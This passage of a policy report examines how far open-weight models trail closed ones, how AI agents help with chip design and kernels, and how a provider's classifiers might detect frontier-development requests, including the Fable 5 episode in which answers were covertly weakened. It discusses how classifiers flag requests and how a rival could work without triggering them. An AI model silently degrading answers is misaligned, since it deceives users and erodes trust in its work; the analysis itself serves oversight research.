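| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities, GLM 5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Ergo | 6 months |

The British figure comes from Hedlin's article, and the Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. None of the six measures AI research directly. *TasteVal* comes closer, but its scores don't convert easily into a lag in months.

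The trend in the gap between closed and open-weight models is also uncertain. In June, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one popular index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). He had doubts about this projection because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on another index by the same testing company.

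Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more optimistic about open models. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading laboratory made an advance, others worked out what it had done, and the gap closed. With each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. But closed laboratories keep improving their models in the meantime, so an open-weight model that quickly matches the first closed agent can still be months behind the newest one.

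If this pattern continues, the gap will be widest just after an advance. A method that let agents choose good research questions would be such an advance, and only the customers of one or two companies might have it for some months.

### Why benchmarks can misstate the gap in use

An open-weight model that trails closed models by a few months can evidently be either a useless substitute for them or a good one. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's R1 was only 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025, yet Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic has made its money from, although Kimi K3's lag was only about a month shorter than R1's.

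Long tasks are one reason a small difference in reliability can matter. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time and another 99 per cent, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the work. On a one-step test, they look almost identical. Over 100 steps, the first finishes 61 per cent of its tasks and the second 37 per cent. Over 300 steps, the figures are 22 and 5 per cent. Real agents catch many of their own mistakes, so these figures are too low, but an agent that is worse at catching mistakes would fall behind on long tasks in the same way.

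Developers also tune their models to popular tests. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which someone writes a benchmark to distinguish current models, developers improve their scores until it no longer does, and people switch to another benchmark. They acknowledge that Humanity's Last Exam, one of the benchmarks they used, has known problems, but it had no close substitute. A developer trying to catch up has a particular incentive to do well on the tests customers look at, so its models' scores may rise faster than their usefulness.

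The coding tool around the model also matters. A closed developer can train its model and tool together, while the recipient of an open-weight model has to supply a tool. This part of the gap may be small, because OpenAI publishes the code for Codex and other good tools are free.

Running a large open-weight model also takes many chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, and holding one copy in memory takes 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, no one could keep more than 16 of these chips outside a monitored facility. One copy can serve many people at once, but a laboratory whose researchers each run several agents would need many copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write,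 also states that serving and adapting the largest models takes substantial computing and expertise.

A recipient without those chips can rent the same model from a hosting company. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The recipient would then depend on another company's service again, but it could switch hosts more easily than it could replace Anthropic.

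Benchmarks in some ways understate how good open-weight models are in use. A recipient can train them further on its own code and keep its data on its own machines, and nobody else can read or refuse its requests. Under Anthropic's June rules, flagged requests for help with frontier training went only to the older Opus 4.8. A recipient that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, may well get better help with the work Anthropic meant to restrict.

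### Whether restriction still achieves anything

Some critics conclude that restricting access is pointless once open-weight models are this close to closed ones. In their view, a recipient who is refused loses a few months of capability and carries on, while the provider loses a customer and any chance to monitor the work. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases and the developers who adapt them are spread around the world.

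Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money, and that Coinbase and Shopify were using models such as Qwen 3 and GLM 5.2. This is good evidence that open-weight models can replace closed ones in ordinary business, but weaker evidence that they can do so in AI research, where a company would have more reason to pay for the best model.

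Suppliers of open-weight AI make the same case, but they have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia's public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, praises open weights for protecting customers from dependence on a single provider, and Nvidia sells the chips those customers would need. Nvidia acknowledges in the letter that a developer loses control of the weights once it releases them.

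Supporters of restriction can accept that it achieves only a delay, because a delay is what they want. A three-month lag matters more when progress is fast. With Kwa's speed-up of 1.77, a provider does in three months what would otherwise take more than five, and if agents tripled its pace, it would do nine months' work. Open-weight developers might speed up as well and shorten the lag, but they would be working with weaker agents and, in China, fewer chips.

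The value of the three-month delay depends on how the provider uses it. Ferren thinks the United States should use its lead in cyber capabilities to give defenders the best tools and patch software before adversaries have similar models. A provider that withheld research help would need a similar use for the time, such as safety tests it could finish within the three months. Otherwise, it would offend the recipient without making use of the delay.

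Closed-model providers are also partly responsible for the open-weight baseline. Cloutier and colleagues list distillation, or training on a closed model's answers, among the ways that open developers catch up. If providers got better at preventing it, open models might lag further behind and refusals would achieve more. To prevent it, they would have to police all their customers, since anyone who pays for an account can collect answers.

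### Whether open releases will continue

The other reply is that developers may stop releasing good open-weight models. Most of the best ones come from China, where the government has begun to consider controls. In July its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and The Wire China reports that the options included barring public release. Nine days after the news broke, President Xi Jinping gave a speech encouraging open source and calling for stronger safeguards. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, took this to mean that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

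On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The controls would cover running a model that contains restricted technology on machines abroad. They would exempt anything already public and access through an API, website or app. Open-source exports would get a simplified licence. Exporters had to start registering some transfers at once, before the rules were final.

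Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS later that month, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long-standing support for open weights. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is still allowing open releases while making clear that it can stop them. Events since the ministry published the draft favour her reading. On 22 October, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out less than two weeks later.

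If China stopped releasing open-weight models, other countries might not fill the gap. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a finding that one of Meta's models "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", and warns that many national AI projects would have to find another model to build on if Meta kept its frontier models closed. Outside the United States and China, the closest to a leading open developer is the French company Mistral, whose models Danish, Bulgarian and Polish projects have built on. Amazon's Ergo suggests that others could fill the gap, though it is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi.

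If developers stopped releasing open-weight models, people would still have the ones they had already downloaded. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back afterward. If Kimi K3.1 Pro turned out to be the last open-weight release, open-weight models would be about 15 months behind closed ones by December 2027, and withholding access to the most capable closed models would matter far more than it does today.

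Recipients might still have a Chinese alternative, because the draft controls don't restrict hosted access. A state that an American provider turned away could rent a model from Moonshot AI or DeepSeek, and China would then have the power to monitor its requests or cut it off. An agreement that included both the United States and China could set common terms for hosted access and open releases. Without China, a provider has to guess what access recipients could get anyway, because Beijing controls that.

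### A recipient that makes its own models

The near-frontier rival's baseline is its own best model, which may be stronger than anything it has published. Its engineers also know how to run that model and adapt it to their work. If the rival already gets a labour gain of 2.5 from its own agents, a closed American agent would add only about 6 per cent to its research output. The benefit could be larger if the American model planned experiments much better, or if the rival needed its chips for something other than running agents. The rival could also distil the closed model's answers into its next release.

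A gain of 6 per cent gives a rival little reason to give up a frontier programme. But if the rival kept its promise to stop improving its own models, access would be worth much more to it after a year or two than on the day it signed the deal, and losing access would hurt it more. A rival that secretly carried on would keep its own models close to the frontier, so cutting off its access would be a weak punishment.

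A state with a small AI sector has no model of its own, but it can run open-weight models built elsewhere. A university cluster could probably host a copy of Kimi K3, and smaller models would be good enough for much of the work in schools and tax offices. Access to a closed model would spare the state the cost of chips and the engineers to maintain them. Because the state has no frontier programme to speed up, a provider gains almost nothing by limiting it to what open-weight models can do.

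## Help with chip design and hardware

A recipient short of chips could ask a hosted model to help design new ones, or to write software that gets more work out of its existing chips. Filling data centres with newly designed chips takes years, but better software can help within months. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 cover help with designing AI chips.

### From an idea to a working chip

Designing an AI chip starts with its architecture, which determines what the chip calculates fastest and how data moves between its processors and memory. Engineers then describe the circuits in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code looks like an ordinary program, but its parts all run at the same time. Engineers verify the design by simulating it and comparing its behaviour with a trusted reference. Layout software then determines where each component and wire will go, and engineers revise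 the design if signals would arrive too late.

At tape-out, the designers send the finished layout to a factory. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuits, and uses them to produce test chips. A fault in the test chips can require new masks and another wait. If the test chips work, the factory begins volume production, and a packaging plant joins the chips to stacks of fast memory. Programmers also have to write software that lets AI models run well on the new chip.

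A general coding agent can help most with hardware description code, verification, layout and software, because other programs can quickly check the results. It can also propose an architecture, but finding out whether the proposal was good may take months. It can analyse measurements from test production and manufacture but can't run the machines.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that verification often takes more than half of a chip project's budget. A software company can fix a bug with an update, whereas a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

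### What AI has designed so far

In 2023, Nvidia further trained Meta's Llama 2 models on about 24 billion tokens, mostly from its own chip documents and code. The result, ChipNeMo, helped engineers by answering questions, writing scripts for design tools and summarising bug reports, but it did not design chips by itself. The largest version beat GPT-4 at answering questions and writing scripts, and roughly matched it at summarising bug reports.

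Google's AlphaChip places a chip's large blocks, which is one part of layout. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones. In 2023, a team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that an older algorithm and a commercial tool often did better. Google replied that the team had skipped the system's pre-training and used far less compute. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum. Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its own AI chips, but outsiders can't compare those layouts with the alternatives. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI in chip design, distinguishes between neural networks that help solve a particular design problem and agents that coordinate other tools. A hosted coding agent could coordinate design tools for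 a recipient, but it wouldn't give them AlphaChip.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write many versions of a program and keeps the best. It found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming chip. But Google acknowledged that its ordinary design software had independently found the same saving at a later step.

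Agents have since taken on whole designs. Krishna and colleagues at Verkor, a company that offers a chip-design agent built on general frontier models, gave the agent a 219-word brief for a simple processor. In 12 hours, it wrote the code, tested it against a simulator and produced a layout. The processor reached 1.48 gigahertz instead of the 1.6 in the brief, which made it about as fast as a low-end Intel processor from 2011. Nobody manufactured it, and the layout was for a model of a factory process that exists only for research.

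The models sometimes reasoned about Verilog as if its lines ran one after another. In one case, the agent concluded that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster. The agent corrected such errors after reading timing reports from the layout tools, but Krishna and colleagues still thought experienced architects had to guide it.

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a version that used models released in April. Given a published algorithm and a short description, the agent spent 80 hours designing an accelerator that compresses a language model's working memory. It laid out the design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. If manufactured, the accelerator would cover an estimated 5.7 square millimetres, less than 1 per cent of the area of the largest AI chips. A shortage of simulation servers limited the test with a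 complete language model to 64 tokens of text. The agent sometimes set itself unrealistic targets, and human review was the main bottleneck.

These are a vendor's accounts of designs it selected itself, but they do show how quickly the work has changed. In December 2025, *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) described two simple processors that an agent built with an engineer's guidance, especially during debugging.

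Independent tests provide limited evidence of how well AI can help with chip design. The best systems solve over 95 per cent of the most widely used benchmark for hardware code, but *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) points out that the benchmark's problems average only 16 lines. Nvidia's *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) has 783 harder problems, including fixing bugs and writing verification tests. Agents may also lack good examples to learn from. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article for investors, argues that most real designs stay inside chip companies.

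The most important commercial case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running AI models. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and credited its own models and the expertise of its partner, Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* noted that it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI. OpenAI later told Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), for *OpenAI Jalapeño*, that AI help had reduced the area of the chip's matrix engine by 10 per cent and that of another set of calculating circuits by 8 per cent. Nobody has estimated how long the project would have taken without AI.

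### How much time faster design saves

Suppose a chip project takes 36 months, with 18 for design and 18 for test production, corrections, manufacture and installation. If agents halve the design time, the project takes 27 months, only a quarter less. Even if design took no time, the recipient would still wait 18 months for the chips to be installed.

A mistake could cancel much of the time saved. If a fault forced the factory to spend six months making new masks and test chips, the project would take 33 months. Agents could also prevent such a delay by catching a fault that human engineers would have missed.

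Jalapeño's schedule follows this pattern. Shan and colleagues put the time from the first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out at about 16 months. The factory got the design in November 2025, and OpenAI had working samples by the following summer. In August, the factory was already producing a revised version that was about 25 per cent more efficient. OpenAI plans to install the first chips by the end of 2026, but most of the planned output will not arrive until the end of 2027. By then the project will have taken about 41 months, 25 of them after tape-out. Halving the time to tape-out would have brought most of the chips forward by only eight months.

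Krishna and colleagues expect teams with agents to tape out the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. Huxiu reports a smaller reduction already under way, from 18–24 months to less than a year. If design in the 36-month project takes three months, the low end of Krishna and colleagues' forecast, the recipient gets its chips after 21 months.

### Software for chips that already exist

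A chip can sit half idle if its software is poor. Most of an AI model's computation runs in kernels, the small programs for core calculations, and each type of chip needs its own. Nvidia's chips have had the best kernels for years, which is one reason developers are reluctant to switch to other chips. An agent that could write good kernels for Chinese chips would increase a rival's usable compute without building a new factory.

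*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao et al., 2026) tested this on six types of chip, including those of the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. Agents had 30 minutes to write each of 110 kernels in Triton, a language that works on all six. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test. The table shows the results for Claude Code and AKO4all, an agent that specialises in kernels, both running on the closed model Opus 4.6. A speed of 1 matches the software already available on that chip, and the speeds cover only correct kernels.

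| Chip | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AKO4all: correct | AKO4all: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 92% | 0.86 | 91% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 88% | 1.09 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 88% | 1.08 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 80% | 1.07 |
| Unnamed chip A | 89% | 0.18 | 84% | 0.30 |
| Unnamed chip B | 96% | 0.89 | 86% | 1.12 |

The agents could write correct code for nearly all of these chips but rarely improved much on the existing code. Claude Code used up to about twice as many tokens on the other chips as on Nvidia's, but the whole study cost only about $20,000 in model use across all models and agents. Some failures came from the chips' own software. Iluvatar's compiler, which translates programs for the chip, sometimes hung or crashed, and a better agent might not have prevented this.

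Open-weight models had more trouble on unfamiliar chips, though not always. With Claude Code, the open-weight GLM-5.0 fell from 72 per cent correct on Nvidia to 37 per cent on Iluvatar, while the closed Opus 4.6 fell only from 92 to 83. A closed model may therefore add more for Chinese chips than for Nvidia's, although another open-weight model, MiniMax M-2.5, scored 69 per cent on both. Zang and colleagues ran most of these tests only once, and stronger open-weight and closed models have since come out.

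Huawei's Ascend chips matter more to a Chinese rival, and they are harder to program. According to *AscendCraft* (2026), programmers have to control memory and data movement explicitly, and models have seen far fewer public examples of Ascend code than of code for Nvidia's chips. Agents can partly overcome these difficulties. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of Ascend tests from Huawei, cites one system that stores lessons from earlier attempts and raised the share of correct kernels from 11 to 83 per cent. Another made 127 existing Ascend routines 1.19 times faster on average.

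OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the best evidence of what agents can do for a chip with almost no software. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers and Codex got three open-weight models running fast on the chip within two months. On selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than human experts' code. OpenAI had designed the chip to be easy for AI to program, and its engineers had a simulator that predicted the chip's speed to within 5 per cent. A recipient working on another company's chip would need similar help from the manufacturer.

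A speedup in one kernel produces a smaller speedup in the whole model. In 2025, AlphaEvolve made an important kernel 23 per cent faster on Google's chips, which cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1 per cent. None of these tests moved a complete training system to a Chinese chip. Doing so would also require software that connects thousands of chips and recovers when some fail.

### What access does not supply

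A hosted model doesn't come with licences for commercial chip design software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate this market. All three now offer their own agents, but *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that these agents still depend on older tools. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys plans to release its seven agents generally by the end of the year and that they can work alongside a customer's own models, but this helps only customers who can buy the agents. The United States began requiring export licences for sales of chip design software to China in May 2025, then dropped the rule in July. Verkor's agent used free layout tools for its first processor, but *ChipCraftBrain* had to leave out 187 of Nvidia's 783 problems because those problems, all on writing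 verification tests, need a commercial Cadence simulator.

The most advanced factories also need lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories can print fine patterns with older machines in several passes, but each pass raises the cost and the chance of error. Jalapeño's designers avoided this problem by using a factory in Taiwan.

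High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor, comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Software can make up for only some of the shortage. Gao and colleagues calculated the shortest time the hardware would allow for each of 1,060 Ascend test cases. In 63 per cent of them, the limit was the chip's speed at moving data rather than at calculating.

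Factories also differ in yield, the share of chips that work. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. For a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 45 per cent, and 0.3 gives 9 per cent. The better factory therefore gets about five times as many working chips from the same number of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on. Designers can make some faulty chips usable by including spare parts, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño's cores and memory channels. An agent could help designers do this.

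Raising the yield itself takes factory experience. Agents do best with quick feedback, but a wafer can spend about three months in an advanced factory before engineers learn whether a change worked. Much of what experienced factory engineers know is also hard to write down, like the tricks of building a laser.

### How far each recipient's chip shortage could ease

For a near-frontier rival with its own chip factories, nearly all the benefit in the first year or two would come from software. Under Greenblatt's rule, a rival that relied on its own chips and made its whole workload 1.19 times faster, the average gain on those Ascend routines, would speed up its research by about 8 per cent. A 1.6-fold gain, which is within OpenAI's range for selected blocks, would speed it up by about 24 per cent. Both the 1.19-fold and 1.6-fold gains are probably too high for a whole workload. The gain could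 be larger if the rival has chips it hardly uses because current models don't run on them, and smaller if much of its compute comes from Nvidia chips with good software.

New designs would begin to help in the third year. They would not greatly increase the number of chips, which depends on the rival's factories and memory supply. AI shrank some blocks on Jalapeño by 8 to 10 per cent. If such blocks filled half of a chip, the chip would be about 5 per cent smaller, and a wafer would hold about 5 per cent more chips. A better architecture or more spare parts could help more, but the rival already has engineers working on both. A provider worried about the next two years therefore has more reason to restrict help with kernels than help with chip design.

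A state without chip factories would have to send its design to a foreign manufacturer, which would be bound by export rules and might lack spare capacity. The state would also have to spread the fixed costs over few chips. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a leading-edge chip project at more than $400 million, or $40,000 a chip for an order of 10,000. Agents could reduce the design cost, but a set of masks alone costs more than $30 million for the most advanced process, or $3,000 a chip for the same order.

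A state with a small AI sector would do better to buy finished chips. Its university cluster probably runs on Nvidia chips, which already have good kernels. When Zang and colleagues had Claude Code rewrite routines from Nvidia's mathematics library, 94 per cent were correct, but they ran at about half the speed of the originals.

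## Telling AI research from ordinary software work

A provider can refuse help with large training runs, or with kernels for a rival's chips, only if it can tell those requests apart from millions of ordinary ones. It sees text and code but rarely sees what the customer will use them for. Anthropic has been trying to identify such requests since June 2026, and its restriction on Fable 5 is the main real-world example.

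### Shared code

Most of the software behind a frontier model has ordinary uses too. A data pipeline that collects web pages and deletes near-duplicates can supply a pretraining run or a search engine. Software that splits a job across many machines and restarts it after a failure also runs weather forecasts. Performance tuning often means multiplying matrices faster, which helps engineers who simulate car crashes as well as those who train models.

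Training code is even harder to classify. A training program reads a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, adjusts the weights and repeats. It does this whether the model will summarise patient records or become a general-purpose assistant. Much of the difference is in a settings file, which gives the size of the model, the number of chips and the location of the data.

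A standard rule of thumb shows how much those settings matter. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a medical model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a general model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes a million times as many. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations falls between the two, so an inspector who could watch both runs would easily tell them apart. But an engineer can ask an agent to fix a bug in the training program without mentioning the model's size or the number of tokens, and the corrected program would work for both models.

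Many small companies now write code of this kind. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) describes a small travel app with two home-made AI components. One turns items into lists of numbers so a program can find similar ones, and the other reorders search results. Ready also adapts models like CLIP, which links images to text. CLIP was a frontier research project five years ago, so any fixed list of frontier techniques will go out of date.

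The table sorts some invented requests by how easily a provider could classify them.

| Request to a coding agent | Type of case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the appointment form on a hospital website | Clear: ordinary | It has nothing to do with training a model |
| Plan a pretraining run for a trillion-parameter model on 20,000 chips | Clear: frontier | Only a frontier developer could carry it out |
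| Design a chip for training large language models | Clear: frontier | The request states the purpose |
| Train a small medical model with code that also works on thousands of chips | Mixed | The model is harmless, but the code is reusable |
| Reproduce a published distributed-training method on a university cluster | Mixed | It teaches students a skill that frontier companies need |
| Test whether a large model's safety training survives further training | Mixed | Safety research can need frontier methods |
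| Delete near-copies from 50 terabytes of web text | Unclear | The text could go to a search engine or a training run |
| Find out why jobs hang on a 500-machine cluster | Unclear | The jobs could be anything |
| Speed up a matrix multiplication written in Triton | Unclear | Triton works on many chips and for many purposes |

More information would settle the unclear cases, but an agreement would need a rule for the mixed ones. A provider could know everything about the medical project and still have to decide whether the reusable code matters.

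### The restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with automated checks for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier model development. The cybersecurity and biology checks openly passed a flagged question to Opus 4.8, but the check for frontier development weakened Fable 5's answer without notice. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, a link to Ready's post under the same title, preserves the original passage from the system card. It gives three examples of how Anthropic could weaken an answer:

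- changing the prompt before the model reads it;
- adding steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually adds a small set of trained weights to alter the model's behaviour.

The limits targeted pretraining, distributed training and chip design. Anthropic expected the affected traffic, 0.03 per cent of the total, to come mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Understanding AI noted that the system card described the limits on page 13. Critics found the passage within hours.

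The next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Silicon Canals reports that the company also clarified that evening that it meant to restrict data pipelines at the scale of frontier language models and kernels for certain non-standard chips. On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card to describe the visible fallback to Opus 4.8, which API developers have to set up themselves. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner.

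The restriction still applies in Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that covers both models, gives distributed training, chip design and kernels for certain non-standard chips as examples. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, though the list is not exhaustive.

Anthropic has also extended the restriction to a cheaper model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged requests to Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 5, which doesn't have this check. This suggests Anthropic now considers Opus 5 safe enough to help with frontier development.

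The restriction probably covers Fable 5.2 too, though this is less certain. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, mentions safeguards only for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. But the introduction to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 also left out frontier development, and the restriction applied to that model. It would also make little sense for Anthropic to restrict Opus 5.5 and not a stronger model.

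The named targets leave out experiment planning, one of the most useful kinds of help for a recipient short of chips. Opus 5.5 planned experiments better than the human experts did in Jaffe and Sherburn's single-chip tasks, which resemble nothing on Anthropic's list. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for research loops in which it tests the effect of removing parts of a system and "hill-climbs machine learning metrics", or improves a score step by step. A narrow restriction spares ordinary researchers, but a rival can do much of its research without triggering the restriction.

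### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate classifier's flags are mostly false when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose that 300 of every million requests are attempts at frontier development. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would produce 270 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 79 per cent of its flags would be false.

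In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are real targets, *t* the share of targets that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other requests that it wrongly flags:

share of flags that are correct = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The table keeps the same 300 targets and 90 per cent catch rate, and changes only *f*.

| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | False flags per million requests | Share of all flags that are false |
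|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 79% |
| 0.03% | 300 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 27% |
| 0.003% | 30 | 10% |

To be right nine times out of ten, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one ordinary request in 33,000.

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 per cent covered all the requests that the limits would affect, including any flagged by mistake. If the estimate was accurate, the hidden version wrongly flagged at most about 0.03 per cent of ordinary requests, well below the 0.1 per cent in the example. But most of its flags could still have been wrong. If only 100 requests in a million were real targets and the classifier caught 90 of them, the other 210 of its 300 flags would have been false.

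The same caution applies to later figures. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists frontier development among the categories with low volumes of false positives as of September. Even a low volume can be most of a category's refusals if the total is small. Anthropic also warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the check. It charges for these refusals even when the model has produced nothing, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A developer who uses automatic fallback therefore pays for both the refused request and the weaker model's answer.

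Precision can improve quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that one update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. If the update removed only false flags, at least 85 per cent of the earlier flags had been false, slightly more than in the example above. But Anthropic may also have decided to allow some questions it had meant to block.

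Coding agents make false flags more disruptive because they send many requests. If an agent makes 100 requests and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 9.5 per cent. Over 1,000 requests it is 63 per cent. In practice the errors would not be independent, since an agent that builds medical models would trigger the check far more often than one that maintains a booking system. After a flag in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Interconnects quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions had no fallback for any reason.

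### Requests, sessions and organisations

A provider that judges each request separately can act at once, but with little evidence. A request to fix a timeout looks harmless, yet forty steps later the agent may have opened a log that lists 4,000 chips and a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. A provider that judges the whole session can connect that log to the original request, but by then the agent may have fixed the timeout.

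Anthropic's checks already use some of this context. They cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory from earlier conversations, so material the user did not write can trigger a check. A hospital engineer might lose access to the stronger model because their agent downloaded a paper on distributed training.

Looking at a whole organisation helps most with the base-rate problem. Suppose two companies each send 10,000 requests a month, and the classifier has the same error rates as before. One does only ordinary work and gets about ten flags, all false. The other devotes 5 per cent of its requests to a frontier training run and gets about 460 flags. The provider can tell the two companies apart even though most flags across all its customers are false.

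A company that trains medical models might also get hundreds of flags, because its code resembles frontier code. The provider could then ask how many chips the company has. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about six months to reach MIRI's limit and about 60 years to train the trillion-parameter model described above. Checking chip counts would clear most projects in a state with a small AI sector, as long as nobody passed the code to an organisation with more chips.

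A near-frontier rival has enough chips and obviously does AI research, so the provider learns little from identifying it. The provider would have to distinguish the rival's permitted projects from its forbidden ones, and would face the mixed cases again. Flags would at least be more reliable if more of the requests were real targets. If a tenth of an AI laboratory's requests were real targets, and the classifier still caught 90 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, only a third of its flags would be false.

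A provider needs records to judge an organisation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a similar approach to misuse in general, combining classifiers that act during a conversation with later analysis of patterns. Anthropic keeps Fable requests for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but a frontier project lasts longer than that, so a provider might need to keep summaries beyond 30 days. A government may object to a foreign company keeping records of its engineers' work. Anthropic is preparing a version in which the automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's systems, which might answer part of that objection.

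An organisation's record can also clear it of suspicion. Anthropic factors "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and runs verification programmes for customers who do legitimate work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its help pages list no such programme for frontier development, so a university group studying distributed training has no equivalent way to get an exemption.

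OpenAI has shown that a provider can sort this kind of work in detail when nobody is hiding anything. In September, it sorted the tokens its researchers' coding agents had used since January into Epoch AI's six phases. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs.

Enforcing a limit on customers would be harder. OpenAI knew that all these users worked in its research organisation, so it only had to decide which kind of research work they were doing. It was also adding up totals, in which mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, whereas each mistaken refusal affects someone. In a related analysis of whether agents had succeeded, OpenAI left out the cases it was unsure about, but a provider has to answer or refuse every request.

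### Visible and hidden limits

Anthropic originally hid the restriction to make it more precise, according to its explanation reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Users can probe a visible limit and adapt to it, so the provider has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden limit can be narrower because users get no signal that they have met it, and Anthropic expected very few false positives. When it apologised, the company warned that making the limit visible could therefore block more harmless work.

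The hidden version would have affected trust in far more answers than it weakened. Ready pointed out that a developer who got a bad answer could not know whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had weakened the reply. For most users, the policy would rarely have been the cause. If 5 per cent of ordinary answers are poor, a million requests would produce about 50,000 poor answers, while Anthropic would have deliberately weakened 300.

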